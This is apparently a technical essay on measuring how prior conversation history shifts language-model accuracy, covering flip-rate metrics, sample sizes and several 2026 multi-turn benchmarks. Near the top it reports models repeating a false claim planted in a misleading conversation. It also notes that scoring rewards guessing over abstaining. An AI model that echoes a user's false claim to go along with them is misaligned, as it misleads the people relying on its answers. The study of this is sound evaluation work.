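Separating abstentions from wrong answers can change the error count considerably. Dutta and colleagues classified 126 replies that models gave with a misleading conversation still in the input. They found that 68 were correct, 36 were abstentions or hedges, 20 repeated the false claim and 2 gave a different wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring would count 58 errors, though only 22 replies gave a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* examined ten influential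 tests and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

If a model judges the replies, it should see each reply with the question and the correct answer, but not the earlier conversation. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. They may differ here, because the earlier conversation can change the style of a reply. The evaluator should therefore check some replies from every setting by hand.

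### Mean change, excess flips and spread

For each question, let p be the probability that the model answers correctly in a fresh chat, and q the probability after a particular history. The evaluator estimates both by asking several times. The simplest measure is

mean change = average of (q − p)

A loss of accuracy gives a negative value. The test also needs the flip rate F, and the obvious correction for random flips is to subtract the rate between two fresh chats:

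F(fresh, history) − F(fresh, fresh)

This correction fails when a history makes answers more consistent. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time in a fresh chat and 90% of the time after the history. An answer from each setting will differ in correctness 42% of the time, while two answers from fresh chats will differ 48% of the time. The corrected result is −6 points, even though the history raised accuracy by 30 points.

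Repeating the question after the same history solves the problem. The evaluator then subtracts the average of the two repeat rates:

excess flips = F(fresh, history) − ½ [F(fresh, fresh) + F(history, history)] = average of (q − p)²

In the example, excess flips are 42 − ½ (48 + 18) = 9 points, or 0.3². Apart from sampling error, excess flips are zero only when the history leaves the probability of a correct answer unchanged on every question.

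To measure path dependence more directly, the evaluator can compare several histories for one question:

spread = standard deviation of q across the histories

Suppose the model always gets the Suez date right after four histories and never after a fifth, a chat about Panama. Its average accuracy is 80%, and the spread (standard deviation) across histories is 40 points. On another question, it might be right 80% of the time after every history, with a spread of zero. Average accuracy is the same for both questions, but only the Suez answer depends on the path of the conversation.

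Random variation inflates the measured spread. With five answers after each of five histories, the question with no real spread would typically show a spread of about 16 points. The evaluator can estimate the random variation from the repeated answers and subtract it from the measured variance before taking the square root.

### A mean change of zero

Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

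| Number of questions | Right in a fresh chat | Right after the history |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |

Accuracy is 70% in both settings, so the mean change is zero, even though half of the affected questions have become much less reliable. If the evaluator takes one answer per question from each setting, an average of 164 answers will flip. Two fresh chats would produce only 36 flips, as would two runs after the history, so the excess is 128, or 12.8% of the questions.

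Tannenbaum (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, which gave a model either a whole conversation or a summary of up to 160 words, followed by the same final message. A judge model estimated user satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 4, and the averages for the two settings differed by only 0.01. Yet it rated 30.8% of the answers as different enough to change what the user might do. The model answered only once in each setting, so some of these differences would probably have appeared between two runs on the same input.

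### How many questions the test needs

When the same questions appear in both settings, the standard significance test (McNemar's test) depends only on the questions answered correctly in one setting but not the other. Şenol used it for the sharded maths tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved 12 of the 48 tasks only when its earlier replies were missing and 2 only when they were present. If the replies made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013, or 0.026 after correction for testing several models). So 48 tasks were enough to detect a 21-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

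Losses after unrelated chats are usually much smaller. Let b be the share of answers that turn wrong and c the share that turn right. The approximate number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size. If 8% of answers turn wrong and 5% turn right, the net loss is 3 points:

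n = 7.84 × (0.13 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,125

A test with different questions in each setting can't use the pairing. Near 50% accuracy it needs about 4,350 questions per setting for the same loss. This table gives the requirements for other losses, with the flip rate held at 13%:

| Net loss | Paired test | Unpaired test, per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,200 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 2,540 | 9,800 |
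| 3 points | 1,125 | 4,350 |
| 5 points | 400 | 1,570 |
| 7 points | 200 | 800 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a test with one answer per question in each setting could reliably detect only a loss of about 7 points or more. The largest loss in the NatWest experiment was 6.6 points.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results makes it possible to detect smaller differences in accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on tests such as HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference had to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 in a paired one. Using a paired comparison and averaging many answers to each question reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more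 noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

Asking each question several times helps a test of histories more when more of the flips are random. Suppose 8 points of the 13% flip rate would also occur between two runs in the same setting. With five answers per question in each setting, the test would then need about 570 questions instead of 1,125. But with only 198 questions, even unlimited repetition couldn't bring the smallest detectable loss much below 4.4 points, because the effect of the history varies from question to question.

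The test also makes four comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Under Holm's method, a common correction, the strongest of the four results must be significant at the 1.25% level. Detecting a 3-point loss at that level takes about 1,600 questions with one answer per setting, or 800 with five. The 800-question version needs about 16,000 replies after histories and 4,000 in fresh chats.

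Six versions of the Suez question provide less information than six separate questions, so Kaplan treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clusters. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes these formulas and also calculates sample sizes.

Comparing two sets of fresh-chat answers from the same model is a useful check on the whole procedure, because they should differ only by chance. Kaplan calls this a null test. When a test shows no change, Kaplan also recommends reporting how large a change it could have missed. With 1,125 questions, a 13% flip rate and a measured change of zero, the 95% range would run from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

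A pass mark has to allow for this uncertainty. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether models return to normal after a user stops pushing a wrong answer. One criterion for recovery was that accuracy on 500 questions could be no more than one percentage point, or five questions, below the clean baseline. If 13% of answers flipped, a model with no real loss would fail this criterion about a quarter of the time. Shnaidman's method has less random variation because it reads the probability of each answer option directly.

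### Why scores that fall by turn don't prove drift

Many benchmarks ask a series of questions and report the score at each turn, but don't ask the same questions in a fresh chat for comparison. *ThReadMed-QA* does this with Reddit conversations between patients and verified doctors. The models answered each of a patient's questions with the earlier exchanges in their input, and a judge model compared their answers with the doctors'. Across 238 conversations, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

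But the later questions differed from the earlier ones. A patient might start by asking what a rash is and end by asking whether to stop a medicine. If the second question is harder, the model could score lower on it even if each question were asked in a new chat.

To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors'. This is how the models scored on the third question:

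| Model | With its own earlier replies | With the doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Only Claude Haiku did significantly better with the doctors' replies, while GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that harder questions explain most of the decline, with a share of 66% to 164% depending on the model. A share above 100% suggests that the control changed something besides the quality of the history. The doctors' replies averaged 62 words, compared with 227 to 386 for the models', so using them may have removed material that the models could build on.

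Both versions also included earlier conversation. A comparison is still needed in which the third question is asked in a fresh chat, rewritten to include the details it depends on. Until someone runs that comparison, the results support harder questions as a major cause of the errors, but we can't tell what share of the errors they cause.

The benchmark's other measures have similar problems. Its consistency score depends on the gap between the best and worst replies in a conversation, which tends to widen with more questions. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. As with the Markov trace, however, clusters of hard questions could produce that difference.

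### Who should write the earlier replies

Giving every model the same conversation history, as the NatWest researchers did, makes the results easier to compare. If each model writes its own replies, the test is closer to ordinary use, but a difference between models may come from their earlier replies.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's score on the last reply depends on which model wrote the earlier ones. The study tested all 81 pairings of nine models, including each model with itself. One model wrote every reply except the last, and the other wrote the last. The baseline was the second model's score when it had written all the replies. The study used 200 conversations each from CoQA, which has questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, which adds instructions, such as keywords to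 include, over three turns.

On Multi-IF, replacing a model's own replies with another model's changed its success rate by between −8 and +13 points. GPT-5-nano did better with any other model's replies than with its own, and gained most from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by nearly 8 points when it followed GPT-5-nano's replies. On CoQA, scores for word overlap with the right answer rose or fell by up to about 4 points, even though the passage was always in the input.

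Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 showed a significant change on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance would produce about four on each test, so most of these effects are probably real. But both tests use connected conversations, in which the earlier replies help to answer the last question or show how to meet the requirements. It may matter less which model wrote the earlier replies when they are unrelated to the last question.

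The changes are as large as many of the reported losses after unrelated chats, so the choice of who writes the earlier replies needs its own check. The main test should use the tested model's own replies. The evaluator can take the user's messages from a real chat, have the model answer them once and save the result. Messages that stand on their own work best, since a recorded complaint about an earlier reply may not fit the new one. On a subset of questions, every model should also receive the same replies, to show how much of any difference between models comes from the replies they wrote themselves.

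### Asking each question on a separate copy

If an evaluator asks several questions in the same chat after one history, the answer to the Suez question becomes part of the history for the next question. Ding and colleagues avoided this in their persona study by asking each question in its own copy of the session.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) used copies of a chat, or forks, to distinguish forgetting a rule from failing to follow it. At the start of a chat, the user set a lasting rule, such as replying in exactly three bullet points. After some related requests, one copy of the chat continued with a new task. When the model broke the rule, the researchers asked it to restate the rule in another copy. In a single chat, restating the rule could have prompted the model to follow it.

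Seven models together failed 79 of 875 trials. In 70 of these failures, or 88.6%, the model could still state the rule correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it. A test of recall alone would have missed most of the failures.

For a test of factual accuracy, the method is more useful than the exact rates, which may be unreliable. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.4% overall in one table but averaged 89% across the five kinds of rule in another, although both tables should cover the same trials. Failures also included replies that followed the rule but did the new task badly.

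### Rewarding the use of relevant context

Like the training data, the test needs cases where an earlier message matters, or a model could do well by ignoring the history. In one version of a chat, the user mentions a peanut allergy, fills in a tax form and asks for a snack. In the other, a message of the same length about hiking boots replaces the allergy. The measure is

context gain = accuracy with the relevant message − accuracy with the replacement

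Suppose the model suggests a peanut-free snack 98% of the time when it has the allergy message and 70% of the time when it doesn't. The message raises the rate by 28 percentage points. The 98% alone would exaggerate how much the model used the message, because most snacks contain no peanuts anyway.

*APeB* (2026), a personalisation benchmark, includes a similar control. Three models chose between items for a user when given no history, the user's own history or another user's history of the same length. The user's own history improved results substantially, while the other user's history gave results close to those with no history. A good model should show the same pattern in a test of digressions.

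The test cases should also include rules that no longer apply. Zhu and Yuan tried a system that restates a rule before each reply. When the user had changed the rule but the system still restated the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the system's list of rules reduced this to zero.

### Tests published in 2026

*When History Helps and Hurts* comes closest to testing both abilities. Some of its tasks require a model to find information in an earlier turn, and matched versions add competing material without changing the answer. Longer histories lowered accuracy for 12 of the 13 models on open questions and for all 13 on multiple-choice questions. But the model needs the history in both versions, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of a pure digression.

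*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested factual claims in conversations that grow from 950 starting questions on law, research, medicine and coding. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models made more unsupported claims in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. The repeated references are better evidence that errors carry over than the rising rate, which could come from harder follow-up questions. But they don't prove it, because a model might invent the same reference again in a new chat.

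Developers' safety reports also include multi-turn tests, but with other aims. Anthropic reports multi-turn tests of harmful requests for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and of election integrity for Opus 5. No benchmark or system card from 2026 seems to report mean change, excess flips and spread for factual questions after unrelated chats.
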